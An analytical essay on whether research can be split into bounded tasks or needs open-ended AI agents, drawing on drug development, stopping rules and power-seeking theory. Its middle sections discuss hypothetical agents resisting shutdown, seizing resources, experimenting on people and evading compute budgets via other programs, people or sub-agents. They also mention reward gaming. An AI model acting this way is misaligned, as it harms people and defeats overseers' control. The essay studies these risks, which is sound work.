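# Does scientific research need open-ended AI agents?

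## What makes a piece of research bounded or open-ended

Scientific research serves aims that have no natural end. Nobody can say when medicine will be finished, or how well physicists must understand matter before they can stop. But the people who fund and manage research deal mostly in pieces that do end, such as grants, trials and construction projects. Cancer research as a whole has no end date, for example, but individual grants for it do. The US National Cancer Institute takes part in the standard grant program of its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's *Research Project (R01)* describes the grant as support for a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project". Each grant generally runs for one to five budget periods of about a year each, after which the investigator can compete for another term.

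AI systems have begun to carry out research themselves, so it now matters more whether research can be divided into limited pieces. Some AI safety researchers expect systems that pursue a goal without limit to cause problems, because such systems would have the same reasons to gather resources and keep running even if their goals were very different (a thesis called "instrumental convergence"). Science may not need these systems if AI can do research in limited pieces, but people will be strongly tempted to build them if nobody can divide the hardest research that way.

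### The aim, the organization and the agent

Research can be open-ended in its aim, its organization or its agent. The aim is what the research is for. The organization is how people divide the work, fund it and decide whether it continues. The agent is the person or machine that chooses and carries out the steps. An AI system counts as an agent when it picks a series of actions to reach a goal, rather than returning one answer to one query.

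A limit on the aim of research, the organization behind it or the researcher does not necessarily limit the other two. Cancer research has an open-ended aim, because health can always be improved further, but each grant that funds it is bounded. The scientist who holds the grant is bounded too, since she goes home in the evening, cares about other things, and would not commit a crime to fund her work. A famous problem in mathematics can instead have a bounded aim that fits in one sentence but no organization behind it, only whoever happens to be working on it in a given decade.

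### Four limits on a task

A bounded task has a stated target, a budget, a deadline and a set of permitted means. People often fix only one or two of these and leave the rest open.

The task of proving the Riemann hypothesis had a fixed goal, but no set budget or point at which to give up. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

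A MacArthur Fellowship, by contrast, limits money and time but leaves the choice of work to the fellow. The MacArthur Foundation pays each fellow $800,000 in equal quarterly installments over five years. It asks for no products or reports and does not evaluate the fellows' creativity during the term. The fellowship is meant to allow a fellow to spend the five years on a question nobody else has thought of.

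The means a project may use can also vary independently of its question and budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent an open research question, six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model and full access to the web. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) also set open questions and a fixed running time, but they switched off internet access. In medicine, the limits on means come largely from law and ethics, such as the rule against experimenting on people without their consent, and they apply whatever the budget.

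A fixed target does not necessarily limit the effort an agent puts into reaching it. *Task goal*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, takes its example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores an outcome as 1 if the cauldron is full by one o'clock and 0 if it is not, and always takes the course with the highest expected score. The expected score is then the probability that the cauldron is full, which never reaches 1 because the broomstick's camera might be faulty or its memory corrupt. If ten buckets make it 99% sure and an eleventh makes it 99.5% sure, the broomstick pours the eleventh. It pours a twelfth for the same reason, and keeps going until the workshop floods.

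The entry's solution is to have the agent carry out a plan with at least a 95% probability of filling the cauldron at least 90% full. Once a plan meets that threshold, no further effort counts as an improvement. A plan that floods the workshop can still pass, because the rule sets a minimum for success but doesn't limit side effects, so the limits on budget and means have to rule out the flood. Researchers face a similar problem in deciding how much confidence is enough, because another experiment can nearly always add a little more.

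### Two senses of "open-ended"

The word "open-ended" has two meanings in this debate, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Du and Chung call a task open-ended when it has no well-defined, objective metric of progress or of scientific value. In their example, from research on how language models work inside, a complete list of the weights and computations in one small circuit describes that circuit accurately, but researchers in the field generally value it much less than an explanation of how the circuit does its job. No formula measures the difference in value, so someone who knows the field has to judge it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark paper, addresses the same difficulty in grading, since a question that no one has answered has no reference answer. It has scientists choose the direction of the follow-up work and write down what a good result would have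 to contain. The benchmark's 15 problems are still open in the sense that nobody knows the answers, but a grader can check whether an attempt succeeds. Whether a task can be measured therefore depends partly on how people set up the question, which they can sometimes change.

The other meaning of "open-ended" is that the goal is to get ever more of something. Another example in *Task goal* is "Make as many paperclips as possible". Success can be measured perfectly by counting the paperclips, but no count is high enough, so more effort always produces a better result, up to the most effort the system can exert.

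Research driven by curiosity is usually open-ended only in the first sense. A biologist who wonders why a certain ant farms fungus cannot say beforehand what a successful answer would look like, but she may still be satisfied when she finds one, and her question doesn't require unlimited resources. Such work can fairly be called "open-ended research", and it can have a fixed budget and end date. An "unbounded optimizer", by contrast, is an agent for which more of the goal, or more certainty of reaching it, is always worth further action. The argument that science is open-ended and therefore needs open-ended agents depends on using the word in the first sense in its premise and in the second sense in its conclusion.

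The first kind can still do harm. Without a measure, an agent has to rely on its own judgment of what matters. Du and Chung warn of a "streetlight effect", in which agents pursue easier questions and then justify them as important. The likely failure is drift toward such questions, which can happen even when a system uses very few resources.

### Optimizers, verifiers and proxies

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective contained in the system itself. This excludes things that work well without searching, such as a bottle cap, whose designer did the optimizing, or a drug molecule, which is the product of a search. A program that ranks a million molecules by how tightly they should bind to a protein is an optimizer, but it is hardly an agent if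 it only prints the ranking. A system that also orders the chemicals, runs the tests and revises its plan is both an optimizer and an agent.

Any search needs a verifier, which is a procedure for deciding whether a result is good enough. The proof checker Lean is an unusually strict verifier because it either accepts a proof or rejects it. In medicine, the verifier is often a clinical endpoint, such as how long patients live, which takes years and many patients to measure. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the aim, such as tumor size for survival. A task whose verifier checks only a proxy can fully succeed without advancing the aim.

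### "Cure pancreatic cancer" as a set of tasks

The United States has about 67,000 new cases of pancreatic cancer a year, according to the FDA, the US drug regulator. Of these, 90% to 95% are adenocarcinomas, which arise in the lining of the pancreatic ducts. Curing pancreatic cancer is an aim far too large to assign to anyone as a task. The development of one recent drug, daraxonrasib, illustrates what researchers do instead.

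The work began with the search for a drug target, the molecule that a drug is supposed to act on. More than 90% of pancreatic tumors carry mutations in the RAS family of genes, according to the National Cancer Institute's RAS Initiative. Finding a compound to act on RAS in these tumors was harder. Earlier drugs blocked a single mutant form that matters in some lung cancers, but a different form is the most common in pancreatic cancer. Revolution Medicines designed daraxonrasib to target the active state of the RAS protein across many mutations.

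The RASolute 302 trial then enrolled 500 patients at 59 sites in six countries, as the American Gastroenterological Association reports in *Daraxonrasib doubles survival in advanced pancreatic cancer trial*; 248 received daraxonrasib and 252 received chemotherapy. Patients had to have metastatic disease that had progressed after one earlier line of systemic treatment, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*.

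Typical limits for the four pieces of work look like this, with RASolute 302 as the trial.

| Piece of work | Stated result | Budget | Time | Permitted means | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target search | A molecule that the tumors depend on | One research grant | One to five years | Cell lines, animals, donated tissue | Grant reviewers, and companies that read the results |
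| Compound screen | A few compounds that block the molecule | A set number of compounds and tests | Months to a few years | Laboratory tests, no patients | The company's managers |
| Trial | A comparison of survival with chemotherapy | 500 patients at 59 sites | Until the planned analysis | Consenting adults who meet the entry rules | The FDA, then doctors and patients |
| Follow-up | An account of how tumors become resistant | A new grant or company study | A new fixed term | Samples and records from treated patients | Funders, companies and regulators |

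In this trial, the proxies improved along with the aim, longer survival. Tumors shrank markedly in 33.2% of patients on daraxonrasib and 11.8% of those on chemotherapy. The median time before the disease worsened or the patient died was 7.3 months on daraxonrasib and 3.5 on chemotherapy. Both measures matter to doctors mainly because they tend to go with longer life. The RAS Initiative gives median survival as 13.2 months on daraxonrasib and 6.6 on chemotherapy. The planners chose the trial's size by assuming the drug would cut the rate of death by 30%, and the actual cut was 60%. The FDA approved the drug on August 26, 2026.

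The trial went about as well as it could have by its own terms, but half of the patients on the drug still died within about 13 months, and nobody has cured pancreatic cancer. According to the RAS Initiative, researchers next want to know whether the drug helps as a first treatment, whether it works better in combination, how well it works in other cancers, and how tumors will become resistant to it. Each question can become another task with its own four limits. The last column of the table matters most for AI because it lists nobody whose only job was to run the search. People with other duties and other information carry the aim from one task to the next.

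The history was also messier than the table suggests. It took decades to turn knowledge of RAS into a drug that worked in this disease, and researchers had to keep going even though, for most of that time, a sensible reviewer could have called the whole line of work a dead end.

### Two positions

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that research can consist of bounded tasks at every level, including planning and management. AI services would perform these tasks, delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler discusses an example from Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, who imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer and pointed out that nothing in this goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody needs to set such a task. Biomedical research already consists of very different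 jobs, from modeling cells to allocating money, and separate AI systems could do and coordinate them while people oversee investments, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. Drexler counts that oversight as part of the job, since law and institutional rules already require it.

Soares holds roughly the contrary position in the post and discussion *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He argues that the hardest work needs a system that keeps pursuing a distant target whatever obstacles it meets. For example, nobody can write out a full plan beforehand for a reasoner doing biological experiments, because the plan would have to branch on every possible result of every experiment. The reasoner has to keep adjusting the plan as results come in. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that one could just ask a system at each point which action would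 best serve the goal, and ask again when there are new results. The system would then need no lasting goal of its own, and a different prompt would direct it to a different goal. Another participant answered that the problem remains, because the model and the software that keeps asking it may together behave like a persistent agent.

Drexler and Soares disagree largely about whether individual researchers have to persist toward a distant goal or whether a series of bounded projects can provide that persistence. Drexler can point to RAS research, where the field pursued one idea for decades through grants that each had an end date. Soares can point out that many of its researchers kept the distant goal in mind from one grant to the next. Du and Chung's experiments give Soares some support, since the findings their AI agents missed were often the ones that took sustained effort to build on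 earlier discoveries.

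## Why an AI agent with a research goal might seek unlimited resources

Soares's concern about systems that keep pursuing a distant target draws on an older argument that an agent valuing only one result has a reason to gather whatever makes that result more likely. Computers, money and energy help with almost any goal, and they are especially useful in research, where another experiment or hour of computing can nearly always improve the odds of a discovery.

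### From a goal to a need for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless their designers deliberately counteracted them. He explained these drives with a chess-playing robot in a 2008 talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

The robot's only goal is to play and win chess games, and it takes whatever actions make that most likely. It would play no more chess if someone switched it off, and less if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to resist both. More computing power would improve its play, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot could spend money on chess books and tutors. Because its goal gives no weight to other people, the robot could start stealing from them without being hostile to anyone.

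Omohundro also assumes that advanced systems will come to maximize expected utility. An agent does this if it scores every possible outcome, weights each score by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. He argues that other ways of choosing waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and never end up better off, so a system that could rewrite itself would remove such preferences. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the same assumption to prove theorems about power, but is skeptical of this kind of argument for it. If real systems choose less consistently than an expected utility maximizer would, the rest of the argument applies to them only approximately.

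In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. It states that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chance of reaching a wide range of goals in many situations. Bostrom lists survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If both are right, nobody can count on a very intelligent system to outgrow a narrow goal or be wise enough to limit how it pursues one.

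Bostrom's argument about resources depends on how easily an agent can acquire them. An agent that could build a self-copying space probe could collect the resources of distant solar systems with a single launch. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use those resources to compute better plans for the planet and build stronger defenses around it. The added benefit might be tiny, but it would still outweigh the extra resources used to obtain it. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology or have equally powerful competitors. The research agents of 2026 fit this description fairly well, since they run on expensive computers that other people own and want to use.

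### Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a 2019 passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies this kind of reasoning to medicine. Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads all the biomedical literature and proposes millions of untested compounds within hours. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumor so that it can test the compounds on everyone at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure.

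In Soares's version, the machine might kidnap test subjects, and it might also multiply robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, a danger that *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) also mentions. The two dangers call for different remedies. A rule that patients must consent would stop the kidnapping and Russell's mass experiment, neither of which requires the machine to seek unlimited resources, since it could stop once it had a cure. The consent rule would not stop the machine from building laboratories. Building one is acceptable, and the harm comes from building too many, so only a limit on scale would help.

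The Riemann hypothesis makes a cleaner example, because a proof harms nobody and the goal is finite. In the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to search for a proof, which kills everyone. People usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, though the trail is thin. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig for Minsky's version, in which the machine consumes only the Earth, while the Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea "possibly originates" with him. (The actual proof, which Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026, needed nothing of the kind.)

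Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, traces the catastrophe to two possible mistakes. In one, the AI wants to help people and takes on the proof as a favor to someone, but fails to foresee that dismantling the solar system would hurt people. Yudkowsky was not very worried about this mistake. The AI could check how many grams of matter an action would affect and think harder about actions that affect a lot of it, and an AI clever enough to dismantle the solar system should be clever enough to see the problem. He also expected many small mistakes of the same kind to show up in the laboratory first.

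The other mistake is to make the proof the AI's only goal. A person who asks for a proof wants people to be alive to read it and would not kill billions of people to get it, but the instruction "prove the Riemann hypothesis" includes neither condition. Making the AI more intelligent would not fix this, because the AI would be doing what its goal requires. A human mathematician with the same assignment is safe partly because she has goals besides the proof.

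### Why a finite target does not limit effort

An agent looking for a proof might seek a solar system of computers, even though a proof is either found or not, because more computing can always make success a little more likely. In the same way, another bucket of water can always make it a little more likely that the broomstick has filled its cauldron.

Suppose that an agent with k units of computing has a 1 − exp(−k/10) chance of finding a proof. Ten units give it a 63% chance, and each further ten remove 63% of the chance of failure that remains. Let success be worth 1, and let each unit of computing cost L on the same scale. The agent then chooses k to maximize

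1 − exp(−k/10) − Lk.

The agent should keep adding computing until the next unit improves its chance of success by only L, the cost of a unit, so that exp(−k/10)/10 = L. For any L below 0.1, the best amount is therefore k = 10 ln(1/(10L)). If a unit costs more than 0.1, the project isn't worth starting. At L = 0.01 the agent uses about 23 units and has a 90% chance of success. At L = 0.001 it uses about 46 and has a 99% chance. At L = 0 there is no best amount, since every additional unit helps a little and costs nothing. The theory of optimal search balances gain against cost in much the same way.

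In this model, even a very small L keeps the best amount low. Cutting L to a trillionth raises the best amount to only about 253 units, because the chance of failure falls so quickly as units are added. In many research problems, it may fall more slowly. If the chance of success is k/(k + 10), for example, the chance of failure falls much more slowly, and the best amount is √(10/L) − 10.

| Cost per unit, L | Best k if success has probability 1 − exp(−k/10) | Best k if success has probability k/(k + 10) |
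|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 46 | 90 |
| One trillionth | 253 | About 3.2 million |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

A finite goal can therefore require a great deal of computing even when computing isn't free. The amount depends on how quickly extra effort stops helping, which researchers seldom know at the start of a hard project.

The result also depends on whose costs L includes. Suppose each unit costs the agent 0.0001 but costs other people 0.0099, through higher electricity prices and lost land. In the first model, an agent that counts only its own cost uses 69 units, while one that counts everyone's uses 23. The extra 46 units raise the chance of success from 90% to 99.9%, a gain of about 0.1, but their total cost to everyone, including the agent, is about 0.46. Economists would recognize this as the same problem as ordinary pollution. In the catastrophic case, the agent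 makes the same calculation, giving no weight to other people's costs, and has the means to impose them.

The agent may also keep gathering resources after it succeeds. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again in case it made a mistake, then run more tests. Each test is far less useful than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by testing and has nothing better to do, it will keep testing and gathering resources for more tests. Bostrom returned to the point in a 2014 book, with a target of a million paperclips. In a passage quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that a sensible agent would never assign exactly zero probability to having failed, because it can rely only on its imperfect senses.

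Yudkowsky had earlier described a kind of goal that seems to escape this problem, one that no later event can undo. Once an agent has fulfilled such a goal, he wrote, its continued existence is worth nothing to the goal. Proving the Riemann hypothesis looks like an example, because nobody can unprove a theorem. But Yudkowsky's point applies once the agent has in fact succeeded, whereas Bostrom's agent acts on its estimate of whether it has succeeded. A computer-checked proof leaves very little doubt, but the checker could have a bug or the agent's memory could be faulty. If L is zero, even that much doubt justifies using a planet of computers, while if L is noticeably above zero, it justifies perhaps one more run of the checker.

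### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares later tried to formalize the general argument mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up how much it values the state of each one. Resources taken from one region let it do more in the others. Having more resources never hurts the agent, so it will take them from a region it doesn't care about whenever it gains more resources than it uses, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than was used to make it. It will trade with others only as long as it gains more by trade than by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that these results follow almost immediately from their assumptions. The results depend mainly on the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the places where people live, and the model doesn't show that a real research system would be.

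In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to assume less about the agent's goal. They used a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward.

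They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could expect to do from there if nobody yet knew what it would be rewarded for:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is an average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets that reward without influencing anything. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

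In their small example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave, and the right-hand room leads to more possible futures than the left. If the reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for the best state on the left and 1 for the best state on the right, the agent shuts down. If the rewards for shutdown and the best state on the right are swapped, it goes right instead.

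Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of rearranging the rewards like this. They prove that if the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabeled copy of those open after another, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second, provided that the agent can't reach either set of futures some other way. In the example, going right is optimal at least as often as going left, which is optimal at least as often as shutting down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the result for agents that maximize their average reward over time. For such agents, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three-quarters of the rearrangements in this example, because the agent can stay indefinitely in four of the states and only one of those is shutdown.

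The theorems are about optimal policies, which training doesn't necessarily produce. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and covers learned policies in a separate chapter. The theorems also leave out most of what people fear. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

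Thorstad's main objection is that a theorem about most rearrangements of an agent's rewards reveals little about an agent whose rewards came from training. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Listing robbery, blackmail and murder as further options would make most rearrangements of the person's values favor a crime, but it wouldn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

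He also imagines extending the example with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal at least as often as entering either room. Developers could then keep dangerous agents busy by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

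This criticism of the theorems seems right, but it doesn't show that trained systems won't seek resources. Developers don't choose rewards at random, but they do reward research systems for getting results, and a system that does so by acquiring more computing power may score well. Whether training teaches restraint as well as competence is an empirical question that neither the theorems nor the objections to them can settle.

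### How much a known research goal changes

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. According to Thorstad and Tarsney, he finds some convergent goals, including a tendency to prefer choices that leave more options for later, but he doesn't count power-seeking among them. Taking power from humanity might even reduce the agent's options, since it could leave fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that we can't show that such an agent would seek power in a troubling way unless we assume more about what it wants.

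Tarsney gives the thesis a partial defense. He models an agent's choices as a finite tree of decisions and chance events, and draws the agent's scores for the outcomes at random, favoring none in advance, to represent ignorance about its goals. He proves that several versions of power are convergent goals in this model, but also that no measure of this kind can rank every pair of options. For example, if one option gives an agent a chemistry laboratory and another gives it a telescope, neither may count as more powerful unless we know the agent's goal. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power includes almost everything the other options offer.

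Much of this uncertainty disappears for research agents, because people know what they have told the agent to do. An agent looking for a cancer drug has an obvious use for a chemistry laboratory and little use for a telescope. We can see that computing and laboratories would help it without relying on a theorem about random goals, so Gallow's doubts about such theorems offer little reassurance. It is harder to predict whether the agent would take these resources in ways that harm other people.

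Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Bostrom's definition combines them. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third and much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. In the computing example's terms, L is large for robbery because of Thorstad's other values. The claim about catastrophe requires agents for which L is close to zero even when everyone's future would be lost.

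He doubts that modern AI systems are like that. He gave GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This answers the version of Russell's story in which the machine is too literal-minded to know what people mean. But it is weak evidence about behavior, because the model only had to answer a question about an obviously monstrous plan. A research agent is more likely to have chances to overstep in smaller ways during a long task, such as by using computers that nobody has told it to leave alone.

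Simple systems do find ways to satisfy a badly stated goal. Thorstad describes a 2017 system that was given the task of minimizing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. There are now also recorded cases of far more capable agents exceeding their tasks. Yudkowsky expected small failures to come before large ones, and so far they have. But he also expected such mistakes to fade as systems became more intelligent.

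### Budgets, deadlines and ways around them

Drexler's bounded tasks seem to avoid this problem, because an agent with a budget of 20 units of computing can't use 23, let alone the resources of a solar system.

A budget can itself become an obstacle to the goal. Omohundro warned in his talk that a powerful system would treat barriers to improving itself as "problems to solve". If its designers blocked it from changing its own code, for example, it might build another program to do the forbidden work. The same reasoning applies to a limit on computing. A budget restrains an agent only if the agent can't get around it or has no strong reason to try.

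The computing example shows roughly how strong that reason would be. With a budget of 20 units, the agent has an 86.5% chance of success. If its score doesn't depend on how much computing it uses, escaping the budget could be worth up to 13.5 percentage points. An agent that loses 0.01 from its score for each unit would choose about 23 units, but after that deduction the extra three would gain it only about half a percentage point. Even a small risk of being caught and shut down would outweigh that gain. A budget therefore works better on an agent that already takes its resource use into account than on one that would use everything it could get.

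Another approach is to write the budget into the goal, so that a proof counts as a success only if the agent used no more than 20 units to find it. If checking the proof also counts toward the 20 units, the limit rules out Bostrom's endless tests. This approach depends on counting all the resources the agent uses. An agent that persuades a person to run a program on another computer, or sets up a second agent to do the work, may stay within a carelessly written limit while using far more than its designers intended.

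Deadlines also reduce the value of gathering resources, because a data center takes time to build and a solar panel has to run for a while before it repays the energy used to make it. An agent whose goal depends only on what it achieves by this evening has little reason to build either. It may still have a reason to take over existing computers, and a short deadline gives people less time to notice. The incentive to expand is stronger in projects that last for years, as drug development and studies of how a disease progresses often do.

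## How to decide when to stop searching, testing or funding

A budget or deadline ends a project whether or not it is still worth continuing. A better rule would end it once the next step would cost more than its likely benefit. Economists and statisticians have worked out such rules for several types of problem. Someone who wants the best possible result has as much reason to follow them as anyone else, because the cost of searching reduces the net gain.

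### Settling for good enough

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), the economist Herbert Simon traces his interest in the subject to a dispute between two officials in 1930s Milwaukee. They agreed on what the city's playgrounds were for but kept arguing over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbooks Simon had studied recommended moving money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The officials couldn't do this, because nobody could measure what a dollar did in either. A research funder choosing between cell biology and clinical trials has much the same problem.

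Simon's alternative was "satisficing", in which the searcher decides how good an option has to be and takes the first one that meets this standard. She doesn't need to know every option or work out the consequences of each. Her standard rises when good options turn out to be common and falls when they are scarce. Other economists kept the assumption that people optimize and added the cost of searching to the calculation. Simon objected that this makes the calculation harder, since the searcher also has to work out whether it is worth calculating more exactly.

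Satisficing leaves open where the standard should be, but there is an exact answer if the searcher knows the odds. Suppose that every attempt costs c and draws a result X from the same source. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on optimal stopping, shows that the best rule is to accept the first result worth at least V, where

E[max(X − V, 0)] = c.

The left side is the average amount by which one more attempt would beat V, counting attempts that fall short as zero. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each attempt costs 0.02, V is 0.8 and the search takes five attempts on average. This searcher behaves like one of Simon's satisficers, although she chose her threshold by maximizing.

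### Which project to try first

Research projects differ in their costs and odds, so a funder also has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, pictured each project as a closed box that costs something to open and contains an unknown prize. Pandora can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best prize. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value z, which solves

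cost = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where x is the prize. If Pandora already had a prize worth exactly z, she wouldn't care whether she opened the box or not. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest z first, and to stop when the best prize in hand beats the z of every box still closed.

Suppose project A costs 1 and pays 10 with a chance of 0.3, while project B costs 1 and pays 5 with a chance of 0.6. Each is worth 2 on its own, but a funder who tries both keeps only the larger payoff. Let z be the payoff in hand at which trying a project would, on average, gain the funder nothing. For A, 1 = 0.3 × (10 − z), so z is 6.67. For B, 1 = 0.6 × (5 − z), so z is 3.33. A funder who starts with A stops if it succeeds and tries B if it fails, which is worth −1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4. A funder who starts with B should go on to A even if B succeeds, because 5 is less than 6.67, so they always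 pay for both projects and the strategy is worth only 3.1.

In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two processes. The safe one is cheaper, quicker and much more valuable on average, while the other is a long shot that usually yields nothing. The company should develop the long shot first, because a big success would end the search and a failure would leave the safe process available. The expected value of this order is only slightly higher (56.3 against 55.9). If the company could develop only one process, it should choose the safe one.

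The rule doesn't depend on money already spent or on the smallest prize a box might contain. But it makes strong assumptions: the prizes are independent, and Pandora can't open two boxes at once or abandon one halfway. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) found that both the order and the stopping point can change if Pandora may take a box without looking inside, as a company might adopt a process without testing it. Research steps also often have a fixed order. For example, nobody can screen compounds against a target before finding the target. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) gives an optimal procedure for projects that branch like a tree, where each becomes available only after the one before it.

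AI developers can use the same idea to use less computing power. They often have a language model generate a fixed number of answers and keep the one a scoring model rates highest. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treated each answer as a box and estimated the threshold from the scores as they came in. Their method matched the scores of the fixed-number approach with 15% to 35% fewer answers on average.

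### What a study is worth before anyone runs it

Some research is useful only because it improves a decision. Suppose a foundation can spend 40 on a program that brings 100 if a certain idea is right and nothing if it is wrong, and the idea has a 30% chance of being right. Funding the program now would lose 10 on average, so the foundation should decline. If it could first learn whether the idea was right, it would fund the program only in that case, for an average gain of 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18. This gain is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any study of the question can be worth.

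A real study can give the wrong result. Suppose a pilot study comes out positive for 80% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones. It will then be positive 38% of the time, and the idea will be right in 63% of those cases. Funding the program only after a positive result gains 0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 40 = 8.8 on average. This is the expected value of sample information, and the pilot is worth running if it costs less than that.

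The foundation could also run several pilots and decide after each one whether to run another. If each pilot costs 3 and the pilots' errors are independent, the best rule is to fund the program once positive results outnumber negative ones by two, and to drop it once negative results outnumber positive ones by one. This rule takes about 1.6 pilots on average and is worth 7.5 after paying for them, while a single pilot is worth 5.8.

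When the foundation funds the program, the idea still has a 13% chance of being wrong. The foundation stops testing because another pilot would cost more than the better odds are worth. If pilots were free, it could always run another, and the value of testing would approach 18. Bostrom's machine, which keeps recounting its paperclips, is in that position.

A funder following this rule would also drop about 24% of right ideas, and might have dropped RAS research during the decades when it looked like a dead end. If three foundations each ran their own pilots by this rule, the chance that all three would drop a right idea would be only about 1%, but the testing would cost about three times as much.

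### Looking at the data during a trial

The foundation can check its results after every pilot without correcting for the repeated checks, because its calculation already includes the harm from a wrong decision. Drug regulators, however, usually want a guarantee that an ineffective drug will rarely pass, whatever anyone believed about it beforehand. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, at which two equally good treatments will appear to differ in one trial out of 20.

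That figure assumes that researchers test the data once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens if they test repeatedly and stop at the first significant difference. The rate of false positives rises from 5% with one test to 8% with two, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 53% with a thousand, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. Each test gives random variation in the data another chance to produce a significant result. An AI agent that reruns its analysis after every experiment has the same problem, and it can reach a thousand tests far sooner than a hospital can.

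In a survey that Pocock describes, researchers had analyzed the results of 33 of 40 cancer trials before the trials ended. Of the 38 trials with an answer to a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule. Pocock proposed planning the number of analyses in advance and using the same stricter significance level for each, which is 1.58% for five analyses. He applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter one, and Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

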